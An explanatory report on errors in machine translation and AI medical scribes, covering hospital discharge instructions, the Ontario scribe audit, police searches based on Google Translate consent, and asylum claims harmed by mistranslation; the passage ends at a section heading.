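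This study tested speech recognition only in UD Talk, which processed the speech of a research assistant reading transcripts aloud. GPT-4o and Google Translate received the typed transcripts, which people had prepared. GPT-4o also received labels identifying the speaker and the type of clinic. The ability to use such context is a real advantage of language models, but a doctor would have to supply it. UD Talk's translations matched Google's exactly for 87% of the 2,450 remarks, so recognition errors can have changed at most 13% of the translations under these easy conditions.

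The gap between the tools is probably exaggerated, because the researcher who chose the 40 remarks for scoring left out any that all three tools had translated identically, which removed the easy ones. Japanese speakers living in Taiwan also rated their satisfaction, but the top-rated tool is ChatGPT in the paper's text and UD Talk in its table. The accuracy scores have no such discrepancy, but they are weak evidence of safety, since a tool with a median score of 5 could still make an occasional dangerous mistake.

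Developers are now building interpreting tools for clinical use, and the results for a free consumer app may not apply to these tools. *Evaluating LingualAI* (2026) compares one such tool with certified interpreters, and *AI-TransLATE* covers a speech tool for intensive care. The LingualAI researchers describe systematic evidence on the performance of such tools as "scarce". This fits the two studies above, which together contain 54 scored passages or remarks, none from a live conversation that depended on the software.

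### Good reports from hospitals

Accounts of these tools in daily use are often more positive than test results. In *Lost in translation*, an opinion column in the *Irish Times*, Emerson (2026) presents AI translation as a good news story and argues that if it can work in an emergency department, it can succeed in most places. The column refers to the emergency department at St James's Hospital in Dublin.

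According to Mc Donagh (2026), in *St James's Hospital seeking tech solution after hiring interpreters 9,382 times*, the hospital was still inviting quotations for a translation tool in July 2026, with a closing date of 22 July. Unless staff were already trying something out, they had used the new tool for little more than four months when the column appeared on 3 December. The hospital's documents asked for ease of use, good translation in a medical context and compliance with data protection law. Neither these product requirements nor the column, which is an opinion piece, is evidence of how often the software makes mistakes.

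The experience may well still be good. The hospital wanted the tool for urgent moments when no interpreter was there, and for quick questions about a patient's medical history. Short questions are easier to translate than the rambling explanations that Feinberg and colleagues used, and a strange answer can expose a mistake. The languages are also fairly favourable for translation, with Ukrainian, Russian, Romanian, Portuguese and Polish making up 70% of the hospital's interpreter bookings in 2025. The alternative in Irish hospitals is often poor. *Breaking the language barrier*, a study of nearby Tallaght University Hospital, describes a system that often falls back on relatives, friends or Google Translate.

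These same facts make it harder to generalize from an emergency department to "most places". An emergency department is noisy and hurried, but much of what people say there is short and concrete. Explaining the side effects of chemotherapy or asking for consent to an operation takes longer sentences, which leave more room for unnoticed errors. Good results in Polish also give no reason to expect good results in Burmese.

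Other hospitals have reported more on convenience than on accuracy. Digital Health's *Translation tech for patients trialled in Northern Ireland* describes a pilot that began in September 2024, in which two emergency departments and some general practices used a pocket translator covering up to 108 languages, and reports that the device was helping communication. At Brigham and Women's Hospital in Boston, researchers interviewed 23 Spanish-speaking surgical patients about AI interpreting, and Digital Journal reports that the patients valued flexibility and having a choice. Monash Health's *Partnering to develop and rollout world-leading AI language translation tool in hospitals* announces an Australian trial with the company Heidi. The trial is to include an evaluation.

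Patients can judge well whether a tool was quick and whether they felt at ease with it, but they cannot tell whether it translated correctly, and clinicians are not much better able to. Feinberg and colleagues cite research on live consultations with translation software in which health professionals said they had achieved their goal more than 80% of the time, but were satisfied with the communication only 54% of the time. Evidently, many of them believed they had communicated the essentials even when they knew the conversation had gone badly. They may have been right, but this is uncertain because nobody had checked the translations.

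### Potential harm and documented injury

The error rates in these studies count mistakes that somebody judged capable of affecting a patient. The Seattle scale had three grades, for errors that harm the patient, impair care or delay it. The lost asthma medicines and the "test tube" were in the worst grade, and a garbled word in a list of reasons to call the cardiologist was in the mildest. The headline rates combine all three grades, so the figure of 92% for Somali does not mean that 92% of sections were dangerous. Including errors that might only delay care also helps to explain why the Seattle researchers found errors in 88% of whole Chinese documents, while Kong and colleagues, who looked for potential harm, found it in at most 6% of Russian instruction sets.

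The Seattle study, the two emergency department studies with blinded translators or interpreters, and the voice study together scored more than 1,800 passages and documents, including the human translations. All four found errors that could matter to a patient, but the frequency differed between studies and varied with the language, the product and the text.

None of these four studies measured whether anyone was hurt. The researchers produced the machine translations to score them, and no patient was treated based on one. A rated error might also cause no harm, for example if the parent watched a nurse check the feeding tube or a cousin who reads English looks at the original sheet.

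The evidence of actual injury is about language barriers in general. Anyaegbuna and colleagues cite a 2007 study of US hospitals in which medical errors were more likely to cause physical harm when the patient had limited English proficiency. They also cite a 2010 report from the National Health Law Program on the high cost of language barriers in malpractice cases. Both predate neural machine translation. They make it plausible that a bad translation can injure someone, but they do not show how many injuries today's software causes or prevents.

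An injury from a mistranslation would be hard to recognise. Suppose a child with asthma ends up back in hospital because the translated plan left out the rescue medicine. To staff, it would look as if the parents had not followed the plan. To find the real cause, someone who reads both languages would have to ask for the translated sheet and compare it with the original. If the instruction had come through a phone app, there might be no sheet to ask for. Few injuries would therefore be documented even if the software was unsafe, so a hospital can conclude very little about its translations from a lack of complaints.

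A fair test would also count what happens without the software. Wu and colleagues cite a study in which only 8% of patients who preferred a language other than English received discharge instructions in that language. English instructions can injure a family that cannot read them, as a bad translation can, and the two injuries would look the same in the hospital's records.

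## Medical notes written by AI from recorded visits

AI scribes now write part of the medical record by drafting notes from recorded visits. Unlike a translated leaflet, a draft note first goes to someone who took part in the visit and can check it against their memory.

That check works better for some errors than for others. *Transforming Cardiology with AI* describes a clinic where the scribe turned the stomach drug pantoprazole into *plantenzorg*, Dutch for "plant care", which any doctor would notice. After a patient described their cancer history, the scribe also advised them to continue chemotherapy, an error that is harder to catch because it looks like ordinary advice. Omissions are even harder to catch. *Knowledge Graph-Augmented Ambient AI for Clinical Note Generation* (2026) points out that a clinician can find one only by reconstructing the visit from memory, which brings back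 some of the work the scribe was supposed to save.

Patients are present at the recorded visit but often never see the note. Specialists and emergency doctors who read it later were not there, so they cannot check the note against what was said, and they have little reason to doubt one that a colleague has signed.

### How one invented allergy could spread

*One note in three* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026) describes a test consultation about chest pain in which the patient's answer to a question about allergies was inaudible on the recording. A commercial AI scribe wrote down a definite aspirin allergy.

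No real patient was involved, so the rest is inference. The clinician may have heard the answer that the microphone missed, which would give them a good chance of correcting the draft. If they signed it without noticing the error, the allergy could pass into the patient's allergy list. Doctors give aspirin early when they suspect a heart attack, and an emergency doctor who saw the allergy would have a reason to withhold the drug. Copying the allergy into later notes would make the mistake look better supported than it was. Fox and colleagues cite a 2010 study that put duplication between successive hospital notes at 54% to 78%, so a doctor might find the allergy in five notes that all go back to one inaudible answer.

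A missing allergy is harder to notice. In another test consultation, the clinician asked about allergies and got an answer, but the note recorded only the prescription. The next prescriber might ask again, or might assume from the blank that the patient had no allergies.

### The Ontario audit

The Auditor General of Ontario's *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Ontario Government* (2026), published on May 12, examined how the province had chosen AI scribes. The province's procurement agency, Supply Ontario, had approved 20 vendors that health-care providers could buy from. During the selection, it gave every vendor the same two recordings of simulated visits, and medical professionals assessed the resulting notes. All 20 approved products made errors.

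| Error in the test notes | Products (of 20) |
|---|---|
| Fabricated information, such as a referral or blood test that nobody had mentioned | 9 |
| Recorded a different drug from the one the doctor prescribed | 12 |
| Missed key mental health details in at least one visit | 17 |
| Missed mental health details in both visits | 6 |

Some notes included fabricated but reassuring findings, such as "no masses found" when nobody in the recording had discussed masses. A later doctor might read that and decide not to check for them.

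These figures count products that made an error at least once, so they do not show how often each product makes errors. With only two recordings, one difficult drug name could account for most of the 12. On the other hand, vendors produced the notes out of the evaluators' sight and signed a statement that they had not edited them. The auditor warned that vendors could have run the recordings several times. If any did, the evaluators saw their best attempts.

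Accuracy counted for 20 of the 530 points in the scoring, or about 4%, while a presence in Ontario counted for 30%. A vendor needed 371 points overall, but there was no minimum accuracy score, so a product could score zero for accuracy and still win approval. The approved products averaged 12 out of 20 for accuracy.

The responsible minister, Stephen Crawford, replied that the errors had occurred in testing, not in use with doctors, according to HR Reporter's *AI systems for Ontario doctors hallucinate*. That is true of these notes, but the province later approved the products that generated them.

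*AI Scribes Move Quickly into Canadian Care Settings* (Glauser, 2026) reports two better replies from physicians. Henry Li, an emergency physician who helped develop a scribe in Alberta, said the tests dated from 2024 and argued that current models are much more accurate. Physicians also objected that the audit had not taken into account their duty to review every note. The audit does mention guidelines telling doctors to review the notes, but it criticized the lack of a requirement for the products to make doctors confirm they had done so. Supply Ontario has agreed to set minimum scores in future and to study whether it can require this confirmation. It rejected the recommendation to give accuracy, bias and security more weight.

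The C.D. Howe Institute (2026), a Canadian think tank, considers the inaccuracies a manageable risk if procurement is disciplined and people review the notes. Two Ontario family doctors who use scribes argue in Healthy Debate's *If AI scribes were the test run* that the fabrications were not the main finding. They are more worried that Supply Ontario relied on vendors' own statements without checking them.

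### Errors in real visits

A pilot at the University of California, Davis, gives a better idea of how often errors occur in practice. In July and August 2024, 31 physicians used a scribe for 7,545 notes. *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI* (Taylor, Jost and colleagues, 2026) reports how the physicians rated 356 of the drafts. They looked for omissions, fabrications, bias and "accidental inclusions", meaning things somebody said that the scribe misattributed or wrongly included, such as a spouse's anxiety medication listed as the patient's. They scored each error by the harm it could do if nobody corrected it.

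| Severity | Inclusions | Omissions | Fabrications | Bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mild to moderate (1–3) | 28 | 57 | 32 | 2 |
| Serious or imminent risk (4–5) | 5 | 7 | 9 | 2 |
| All, with share of the 356 notes | 33 (9.3%) | 64 (18.0%) | 41 (11.5%) | 4 (1.1%) |

Serious errors appeared in 19 of the rated notes (5.3%). They included a false statement that a patient had diabetes and the omission of a CT scan that the clinician had discussed. If the rated notes were typical, about 400 of the 7,545 drafts contained a serious error before review.

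The true figure could well be higher. The physicians rated their own visits from memory, typically about four hours later, so they could not count an omission if they had forgotten the missing detail. They were also volunteers, and most rated fewer notes than the project team had asked for.

The vendor supplied editing data for 960 notes, and physicians had left 14.9% of those unchanged. The physicians may have read these notes and found nothing to change, since 68% of the rated drafts needed no correction.

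### Why published error rates differ so much

Published rates of fabrication in medical summaries range from 1.47% to 61.6%, according to *MEDAI-LLM-SUMM*, a reporting checklist for such studies. The lowest figure comes from *A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs* (Asgari, Montaña-Brown and colleagues, 2025), in which a 2023 version of GPT-4 wrote 450 notes from 25 transcripts of mock consultations, using 18 set-ups. Two doctors checked each note against its transcript, and a senior clinician settled disagreements.

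Of the 12,999 sentences in the notes, 191 (1.47%) contained fabricated content, and 84 of those (44%) were major, meaning they could change the patient's diagnosis or treatment. The doctors also found 1,712 omissions, equal to 3.45% of the 49,590 sentences in the transcripts, and 286 of those (16.7%) were major. *Knowledge Graph-Augmented Ambient AI for Clinical Note Generation* quotes the 1.47% and 3.45% rates side by side as if both described the notes, which makes omissions look only about twice as common as fabrications. The notes averaged 0.4 fabrications and 3.8 omissions each. A fabrication was more likely to be major, but there were still more than three times as many major omissions as major fabrications.

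As with translated documents, a low error rate per sentence can still leave errors in many notes. The average note had 29 sentences, so at a fabrication rate of 1.47% per sentence, about 35% of notes would contain at least one fabrication, or fewer if the fabrications were concentrated in certain notes.

The 1.47% figure is an average across good and bad set-ups, not the rate of any one product. When GPT-4 had to break the transcript into separate facts first, it produced 25 major fabrications in 25 notes, while one of the best set-ups produced only one. GPT-4 worked from written transcripts, so the study leaves out speech recognition errors. Asgari and colleagues started from the prompts in their own product and had an interest in showing that it could be made safe.

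The reported error rate depends at least as much on how strict the reviewer is as on the unit counted. Fox and colleagues ran 142 consultations, most of them mock, through three commercial scribes in June and August 2026 and got 565 notes. A language model looked for possible errors, two models then tried to refute each one, and a third settled disagreements. Under this strict standard, 31.3% of the notes contained at least one error. The rate was 24.8% when invented names, sexes and dates, which a real patient record might have prevented, were not counted.

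The researchers then took 115 of the notes and changed only the instruction to the reviewing model. The model found errors in 27.8% of the notes when told to reject a suspected error if there was any defensible reason to, and in 96.5% when told to keep any that a reasonable reviewer would want corrected. A vendor and a critic could therefore honestly publish very different error rates for the same notes.

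Two clinicians checked samples of the errors without knowing how the models had classified them. One agreed that 20 of 21 confirmed errors were real, and the other agreed on all 12. They also judged all 13 of the rejected errors they saw to be real, which suggests that the strict count is too low. Fox and colleagues acknowledge that clinicians may instead tend to accept any error they are asked to check.

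These results partly address Li's point about the age of the Ontario tests. Scribes on sale in the summer of 2026 still made dangerous mistakes. One halved a paracetamol dose, and another replaced a patient's ibuprofen for cramps with nifedipine, a blood pressure drug. Two of the three described physical examinations in notes of telephone calls. The products may still be much better than those of 2024, but nobody has published a retest on the Ontario recordings to measure any improvement.

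### Visits with an interpreter or an accent

A clinician who works through an interpreter is less able to check the draft note, because they remember only the interpreter's version of what the patient said. In August 2025, Rabotin, Aguilar and colleagues tested whether AI scribes repeat interpreters' errors (*Propagation of Interpreter Errors by Ambient AI Scribes*, 2026). Three Spanish-speaking medical students acted out five visits containing 20 deliberate interpreting errors, and the researchers played the recordings to two scribes. The first scribe carried 11 of the errors into its notes and the second carried 12. Of the 10 errors in interpreting the patient's words, the first scribe repeated 8 and the second repeated all 10. Of the 10 errors in interpreting the clinician's words, the first repeated 3 and the second repeated 2.

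In one scene, the clinician asked about black stools or bright red blood, but the interpreter asked only about the blood. The patient said no. Both notes recorded that the patient denied having black stools, a possible sign of internal bleeding, although the patient never heard that question. The clinician would not catch the error by reviewing the note, because they would remember asking about both and being told no.

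Sometimes a scribe was more accurate than the interpreter. When a caregiver described a child's cough and wheezing, the interpreter left out the wheezing, and one scribe recovered it from the Spanish. But a clinician who had heard only the English might take the wheezing for a fabrication and delete it. A scribe that flagged the disagreement would be more useful than one that silently chose a version. The study used 20 scripted errors in one language pair, so it shows that these problems can happen but gives only a rough idea of how often.

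Less is known about how accents affect these notes. Supply Ontario asked vendors to describe how they controlled bias but did not ask for test results, and the Auditor General of Ontario warned that scribes could misinterpret people with different accents. Speech recognisers make more errors with some accents, so those patients' notes probably start from worse transcripts, but the effect on the finished note is uncertain. *Evaluating the Usability, Technical Performance, and Accuracy of Artificial Intelligence Scribes* (Ha, Choon-Kon-Yune and colleagues, 2025) tested six products on four simulated visits and found that some wrote excellent notes from slightly faulty transcripts, while others wrote worse notes from better transcripts.

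### What clinicians gain

Doctors have good reasons to like these tools. *Ambient AI Scribe Implementation in an Ambulatory Setting* (Harvey, Morita and colleagues, 2026) followed 79 clinicians in Hawaii who used the scribe Abridge from December 2024 to February 2025. Among the 45 who used it most, time spent on notes fell from 66.2 to 52.6 minutes a day. Across all 79, the average rating for the mental demand of working on notes fell from 12.3 to 6.6 on a 20-point scale.

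A saving of 21% is far below the 70% to 90% reduction in paperwork time that HR Reporter attributes to OntarioMD, a subsidiary of Ontario's medical association. Burnout in Hawaii fell from 59.5% to 50.6%, but this could be due to chance. Glauser cites a study of 263 US physicians in which burnout fell further, from 51.9% to 38.8% after 30 days. Doctors also say they can look at the patient instead of the keyboard. In Hawaii, patients' ratings of how carefully their clinician listened hardly changed, but they were already above 92%.

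AI notes may also be better than the notes they replace. Asgari and colleagues cite earlier research in which notes written by people averaged one error and four omissions each. In *Performance, acceptability, and impact of ambient listening scribe technology*, 18 AI notes averaged 37.1 out of 40 for quality, compared with 34.6 for clinicians' notes on the same appointments. The AI notes were more thorough and better organised but slightly less accurate, scoring 4.67 out of 5 for accuracy against 4.83. But Fox and colleagues describe a larger comparison from 2026 in which 30 raters judged notes from 11 AI scribes worse than those from 18 human note-takers on every measure. So it is unclear whether an AI scribe raises or lowers the number of errors in the record.

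### Deleted recordings and patients' corrections

A recording of the visit could settle a dispute about what somebody said, but it may no longer exist. In *OpenAI's transcription tool hallucinates more than any other, experts say*, Burke and Schellmann (2024) reported for the Associated Press that more than 30,000 clinicians and 40 health systems had started using an AI scribe from the company Nabla. Nabla had built the scribe on OpenAI's Whisper, which fabricated text in about 1% of short clips in 2023 tests. OpenAI advised against using Whisper for high-stakes decisions. Nabla erased the audio for what it called "data safety reasons". William Saunders, a former OpenAI engineer, objected that "you can't catch errors if you take away the ground truth."

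Nabla replied in a blog post (quoted in TechYes, 2024) that transcripts did not go directly into the patient's record, and that a language model checked each fact against the transcript and the patient's context. This check should catch facts that the software invented while drafting the note. It would be much less useful against a sentence that Whisper had invented, because that sentence would already be in the transcript. Nabla also said that in 9 million visits nobody had reported hallucination as a significant issue, but without the audio, clinicians could report only errors they noticed from memory.

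The vendor Abridge kept audio and transcripts for 30 days instead of deleting them at once, according to the Hawaii study. That gives a doctor time to check a doubtful note from last week, but it doesn't help a patient who learns of a false allergy a year later. Oversight has also tightened in England, where the health service told hospitals in April 2025 to use only scribes registered as medical devices.

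Keeping recordings longer increases the risk to patients' privacy, because recordings contain intimate details that are left out of the note. In September 2024 an unapproved transcription tool at an Ontario hospital recorded a meeting about patients and sent the notes to current and former staff. A California lawmaker told the Associated Press that she had refused to let her child's health network share the audio of a visit with technology companies. A reasonable compromise might be to keep each recording until the patient has had a fair chance to read the note.

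The patient is often the only person besides the clinician who knows what was said at the visit. In the United States, the federal HIPAA privacy rule lets patients see their records and request corrections, but a provider can refuse if it considers the record accurate. Once the recording is gone, the patient can dispute the signed note only from memory. Patients also need to know that the note may contain errors, and those who read little English may be unable to check it.

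Li often repeats key details back to patients during the visit so that the scribe records them correctly. This also lets patients correct mistakes without reading anything, before the software drafts the note.

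## Police encounters, asylum claims and courts

In a legal dispute, a mistaken transcript or translation usually helps one side, which then has a reason to defend it, whereas a hospital gains nothing from a false allergy in a patient's notes. Exact wording also has legal force. American police can search a car without a warrant if the driver agrees, so a prosecution may depend on which verb the software used to translate the officer's request. The output then becomes evidence, and officials may quote it months later to a person who never saw it, cannot read it and has no recording to check it against.

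### "Can I search the car?"

At about 3 a.m. on September 21, 2017, Trooper Ryan Wolting of the Kansas Highway Patrol stopped Omar Cruz-Zamora over a suspended registration. Cruz-Zamora spoke very little English and Wolting spoke no Spanish, so Wolting typed questions into Google Translate on the patrol car's laptop. Cruz-Zamora read the Spanish off the screen and answered aloud. After some questions about his trip, he mentioned having $7,700 in cash in the car. Wolting testified that he then typed either "Can I search the car" or "Can I search your car", and pointed to his eyes and to the car. By Wolting's account, Cruz-Zamora answered "yeah, yeah go" and told him not to steal the money. Wolting found about 14 pounds of methamphetamine and cocaine.

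In *United States v. Cruz-Zamora* (2018), the U.S. District Court for the District of Kansas had to decide whether Cruz-Zamora's answer to a machine-translated police question was consent to search his car. Google Translate turned "Can I search the car" into "¿Puedo buscar el auto?", which is closer to "Can I look for the car?" Translating the Spanish back with the same software produced "Can I find the car". English uses "search" for looking inside something and "search for" for trying to find it, while Spanish uses separate verbs. Each Spanish word was defensible by itself, but because the car was right there, Cruz-Zamora had to guess the purpose of the question.

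The government had to prove that the consent was "unequivocal and specific and freely and intelligently given", and Judge Carlos Murguia found that it had not. The patrol car's camera had recorded Cruz-Zamora's answers, but nobody had kept the typed questions or the Spanish on the screen, so the government could not show which question he was answering. Just before he said yes, he had told Wolting that he did not understand. An interpreter who reviewed the recording counted nine such moments during the stop. Murguia contrasted this with two earlier Kansas cases in which the drivers' behaviour showed they had understood. One had read a search request written in Spanish, and the other had described on a recorded jail call how the officer asked to look in the back of the car.

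The government also argued that the mistake was Google's. American courts sometimes admit evidence from an unlawful search if the officer reasonably relied on somebody else's mistake. The government added that an officer who speaks no Spanish can never tell whether an app's or a person's interpretation is accurate. Hospitals face the same objection when they insist on human interpreters. Murguia did not answer the comparison directly, but replied that Wolting had admitted that a live interpreter would be more reliable and that he had other options. Murguia wrote that Google Translate might be reasonable for asking a driver's name or destination, but not for obtaining consent to a search that would otherwise be illegal. Under that standard, the acceptable tool depends on the stakes of the question, which seems more workable than approving or banning an app outright.

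In the Pennsylvania case, Trooper Jeremy Hoy stopped Vismani Canales Carmenates on Interstate 80 on December 12, 2018, and told him that they "could make it work" with Google Translate. They passed Hoy's phone back and forth to speak into it. The app left many of Carmenates's answers untranslated and turned others into nonsense, such as "you already see the see a bear for the girl the suitcase". (There was a large stuffed bear in the back of the car.) Hoy then used the app to ask whether he could "see" the luggage, and the software may have translated that crucial word correctly.

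Carmenates said "sí", walked to his car and took out a suitcase. Hoy pointed to a different bag and gestured for him to open it. It contained marijuana, and Hoy found about 39 pounds in all. Hoy had asked to see the luggage, and Carmenates testified that he thought Hoy simply wanted to see it. The ambiguity was already in Hoy's English, so a better translation program would not have removed it.

The trial judge excluded the drugs from evidence. A panel of the Pennsylvania Superior Court reversed that decision in September 2020, but the court withdrew the panel's ruling and reheard the case before nine judges. *Commonwealth v. Carmenates* (Dubow, 2021) upheld the trial judge's decision. Hoy knew that the app made mistakes and had Spanish consent forms in his car, but he chose to ask through the app and used a vague word. By the end he had resorted to pointing. The trial judge also faulted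 Hoy for keeping Carmenates standing in the December cold without a jacket while Hoy sat in a heated car, and for never telling him that he could refuse. It is hard to know how the case would have gone if the bad translations had been the only problem.

### Searches that courts upheld

Other courts have accepted consent obtained through the same app. *United States v. Javier Alejandro Ceja-Torres* (Griffin, 2025), a federal appeals court opinion, describes a stop in Kentucky that must have taken place by 2023, when the appeal began. Trooper Ethan Whitlock typed his questions into Google Translate and showed the Spanish to the driver, Javier Ceja-Torres, who answered aloud in English. When Whitlock asked to search the vehicle, Ceja-Torres nodded, and Whitlock found drugs.

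Ceja-Torres argued that even simple sentences can be mistranslated, and produced screenshots in which Google Translate had translated "search" as the Spanish for "register". Griffin called this concern hypothetical because nothing showed that the error had happened at the roadside. Ceja-Torres had not looked confused, though he presumably would have if a trooper had asked to register his car. Whitlock had also testified that, in his experience, Spanish speakers understood the translations and were obviously confused when they did not.

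That last point is weaker than it sounds, because Whitlock could count only the misunderstandings he noticed, and he would have no sign that a driver had misread a question if the driver just nodded. The screenshots are weak evidence too. If the Spanish word was *registrar*, it was probably right, because *registrar* is an ordinary verb for a police search and also means "to register". Anyone who translated it back into English could easily see an error where there was none.

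In February 2020, Corporal Mark Conrad used Google Translate to tell Brenda Ramirez-Mendoza that he "would like to search the car to make sure, okay?" The Spanish translation apparently used *registrar*. In *United States v. Ramirez-Mendoza* (2021), the U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Pennsylvania refused to assume that this meant "search", because the government had offered no evidence that it did, though a bilingual witness could have settled the point.

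The judge, Matthew Brann, rejected the consent because the app may have mistranslated the request to search the car. An FBI linguist translated the app's Spanish as "I like to search the car to make sure that it is all right." If the linguist was right, the app had dropped the "okay?" and turned the request into a statement, which is much harder to refuse. Ramirez-Mendoza said "uh-huh" and nodded. Earlier in the stop, the app had given Conrad the translation "my boyfriend is a trailer" when the boyfriend drove a truck, so Conrad had reason to know it could make mistakes. Brann accepted that the app worked reasonably well for much of the conversation, but said it "need only fail once" to undo a person's consent.

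Ramirez-Mendoza still lost, because Conrad had enough grounds to search without her consent. She had shown Conrad somebody else's licence, and her car smelled strongly of air freshener and had a single key in the ignition, which police associate with drug couriers. Several other details added to these grounds. The share of searches that courts uphold is therefore a poor measure of how often they trust the translation.

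Two more federal courts accepted translated consent. *Google Translate Might Not Always be the Best Way* (Grosdidier, 2019) describes the Texas case *United States v. Salas Antuna*, in which a trooper asked in English, "Can I look? Can I search?" and pointed to his eyes. He also asked "¿Puedo buscar?", a phrase he had found with Google Translate. The driver opened the trunk, which is far better evidence of understanding than a nod. The judge considered the Spanish imprecise but held in 2017 that the trooper had acted in good faith. In *United States v. Mendez-Bernal*, a 2020 case from Georgia that Brann summarises, the government produced a certified translation of the whole conversation, which showed that the driver had agreed.

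The rules of appeal also partly explain the opposite outcomes. Appeals judges mostly accept a trial judge's findings of fact, and the trial judge believed the trooper in Kentucky but found a serious language barrier in Pennsylvania. The two appeals are therefore weaker evidence about Google Translate than they appear. The missing text mattered more. In Kansas, nobody had saved the translated questions, and that counted against the government. Griffin counted the lack of evidence of a mistranslation against Ceja-Torres, but the opinion mentions no saved copy of the Spanish that Ceja-Torres read, and without one he could hardly have found such evidence. The Georgia case shows that a record can help the police just as much, and saving the text on the screen would take almost no effort.

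A printed consent form avoids many of these problems, because a qualified translator can check it once, before any officer uses it, and the signed copy remains as a record. Brann called an accurately translated form, read and signed by the suspect, the apparent "gold standard". Forms can still contain errors. A Tennessee court rejected one in 2002 because its mistakes made it nonsensical, while Griffin cites a 2011 ruling that upheld a home search although the Spanish form mistranslated "search". A form also does not help a driver who cannot read, or who speaks a language for which the police have no form.

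### How a changed pronoun can sink an asylum claim

People who flee a country often bring few documents, so officials judge their claims partly by whether their accounts agree. Officials may compare a written application, an interview and testimony in court, each of which may have had a different translator. If two accounts conflict, the applicant looks dishonest, even when translation software created the conflict, because an official who reads only the English can't tell the difference.

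The best-described case involves a Pashto-speaking woman from Afghanistan. According to an account in the AI Incident Database, a US court denied her asylum claim because her written application did not match her interviews. She had said in the interviews that she went through a particular event alone, but in the application, other people seemed to be with her. In 2020 Uma Mirkhail, a translator who specialises in Afghan languages, reviewed the documents and found that an automatic translation tool, which the account does not name, had changed "I" to "we".

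Neither the grammar nor the story revealed the error, because "we" is correct English and a refugee might well have travelled with others. The judge compared two texts, but both were outputs. Only someone who could read the Pashto could see that the woman had not changed her story, and by the time someone did, she had already lost her claim.

Errors in dates and names can do similar damage. The Star's *AI's 'insane' translation mistakes endanger US asylum cases* (2023) lists wrong time frames, muddled pronouns and names translated as months of the year. If software turns a brother's name into a month, the statement omits the brother and includes a date the applicant never gave. When the applicant mentions the brother at the interview and cannot explain the date, both appear to contradict the statement.

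Mistranslating a single noun can also change what an asylum claim is about. A woman who had survived domestic violence described abuse by *mi jefe*, which literally means "my boss" but can colloquially mean "my father". According to Respond Crisis Translation's *The Guardian on Respond's language rights interventions*, software translated it as "my boss", and officials at first denied her asylum. The journalist Andrew Deck told PBS in 2023 that a translator had found machine translation tools poor at military ranks in Pashto and Dari. Many Afghans fear persecution because they worked with American or allied forces. If a translation gives an applicant the wrong rank, their account may no longer match the service record meant to support it.

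Nearly all of these examples come from Respond Crisis Translation, a network of more than 2,500 translators. Its founder, Ariel Koren, told reporters that it had "countless examples" of such errors. The group had translated more than 13,000 asylum applications by 2023, so it is well placed to find them, but it sees the cases that went wrong and provides the human alternative to machine translation. Neither the group nor the journalists reported how many machine-translated applications contained no harmful error, so we cannot calculate an error rate to compare with those for discharge instructions. The examples also date from 2023 or earlier, and current language models may handle *mi jefe* better, especially if given the whole statement.

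The known cases are probably a small part of the total. The Afghan woman learned what had happened because a Pashto translator reread her file. An applicant who never meets such a translator knows only that a judge found the story inconsistent. Respond Crisis Translation's *AI Machine Translation Jeopardizing Afghan Asylum Claims* adds that the US government often denies applications over minor technicalities. If so, even an error in a minor detail could lead to a denial.

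A US rule issued in July 2026 makes the written application more important by letting asylum officers send some applicants to immigration court without interviewing them first. MALDEF (2026), a Latino civil rights organisation, objects that the rule lets officers judge credibility from paper applications alone. The government describes it more narrowly, as a way to skip interviews for people who are ineligible, according to Law360's *DOJ Says Groups Can't Halt Rule Skipping Asylum Interviews*. An interview can expose a mistranslation, as it did for the Afghan woman, though in her case the court took the error for a lie. Without an interview, an officer who doubts a sentence cannot ask the applicant about it. The applicant can still explain it to an immigration judge, but only once deportation proceedings have begun.

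### What immigration authorities use

US immigration agencies have used consumer translation software for years. A 2019 ProPublica investigation, cited in Taipei Times (2023), found that officials were instructed to use Google Translate when vetting refugees' social media posts. Such posts are full of slang and jokes that software can mistranslate, and the Palestinian worker's 2017 "good morning" post shows the risk of relying on a translation when nobody who reads the language has checked the original.

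Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) uses its own live translation tool, built with Microsoft Azure, in immigration interviews. FedScoop's *Homeland Security’s updated AI inventory raises more questions than it answers* (2026) reports that the government's public list of AI systems gives June 2025 as the tool's starting date, although the version published in January 2026 described the tool as not yet in use. The government classes it as "high-impact", so ICE must test it before use, monitor it for harm, train its staff and provide a way to appeal. Tom Bowman of the Center for Democracy & Technology praised ICE for disclosing the vendor, the risks and the precautions, but objected that the tool had been running for a year before the public could know.

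FedScoop reports no error rates for ICE's tool. Microsoft's Azure translator did far worse in Somali than in Spanish on the Seattle hospital's instructions from 2023 and 2024. ICE's tool may use different components, but it also needs to be tested in each language. A right to appeal would do little to help applicants unless ICE keeps the recorded speech with the translation, because they would otherwise have to dispute an English sentence from memory.

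ICE had professional language services available when it adopted the tool. Its fact sheet, ICE (2025), reports $4.5 million spent on professional interpretation, translation and transcription in the 2024 fiscal year, and a 57% rise in requests for written translation and audio transcription. That rise may explain why ICE turned to software, but ICE could have run the tool alongside the professional services and measured the difference.

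Britain's Home Office, which decides asylum claims, uses a language model to summarise transcripts of asylum interviews for its caseworkers. Open Rights Group's *The Use of ChatGPT in Asylum Decisions* (2026) identifies the model as GPT-4o, which dates from 2024. In a pilot that the Home Office evaluated in April 2025, staff removed 9% of the summaries because they were inaccurate or incomplete. All asylum caseworkers got the tool in April 2026.

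The results since then look worse. Illingworth (2026), in *The Home Office Is Using AI to Summarise Asylum Interviews*, reports that the Home Office checked 203 summaries and 45 of them (22%) failed. If those 203 were a random sample, the true failure rate would probably be between about 17% and 28%. But the Home Office has not published its marking form or its sampling results, so a "failure" could be anything from a missing date to an invented arrest, and the checkers may have been stricter than those in the pilot. Open Rights Group, which campaigns against the use of AI in immigration decisions, found that experts had checked only 0.3% of the summaries generated between April and July. The group describes this as no quality assurance at all, which is a slight exaggeration, but so few checks protect almost none of the people concerned.

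Claimants are allowed to correct the record of their interview but not to see the summary, and the Home Office does not tell them that software wrote it. They are in a weaker position than patients with an AI scribe, who can at least ask to see the note. A caseworker who doubts a summary can check the transcript, but if the summary omits a threat or a beating, the caseworker has no reason to doubt it. According to a legal opinion that Open Rights Group commissioned in March 2026, denying people the chance to correct inaccurate summaries may break data protection law.

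### A ChatGPT translation before a tribunal

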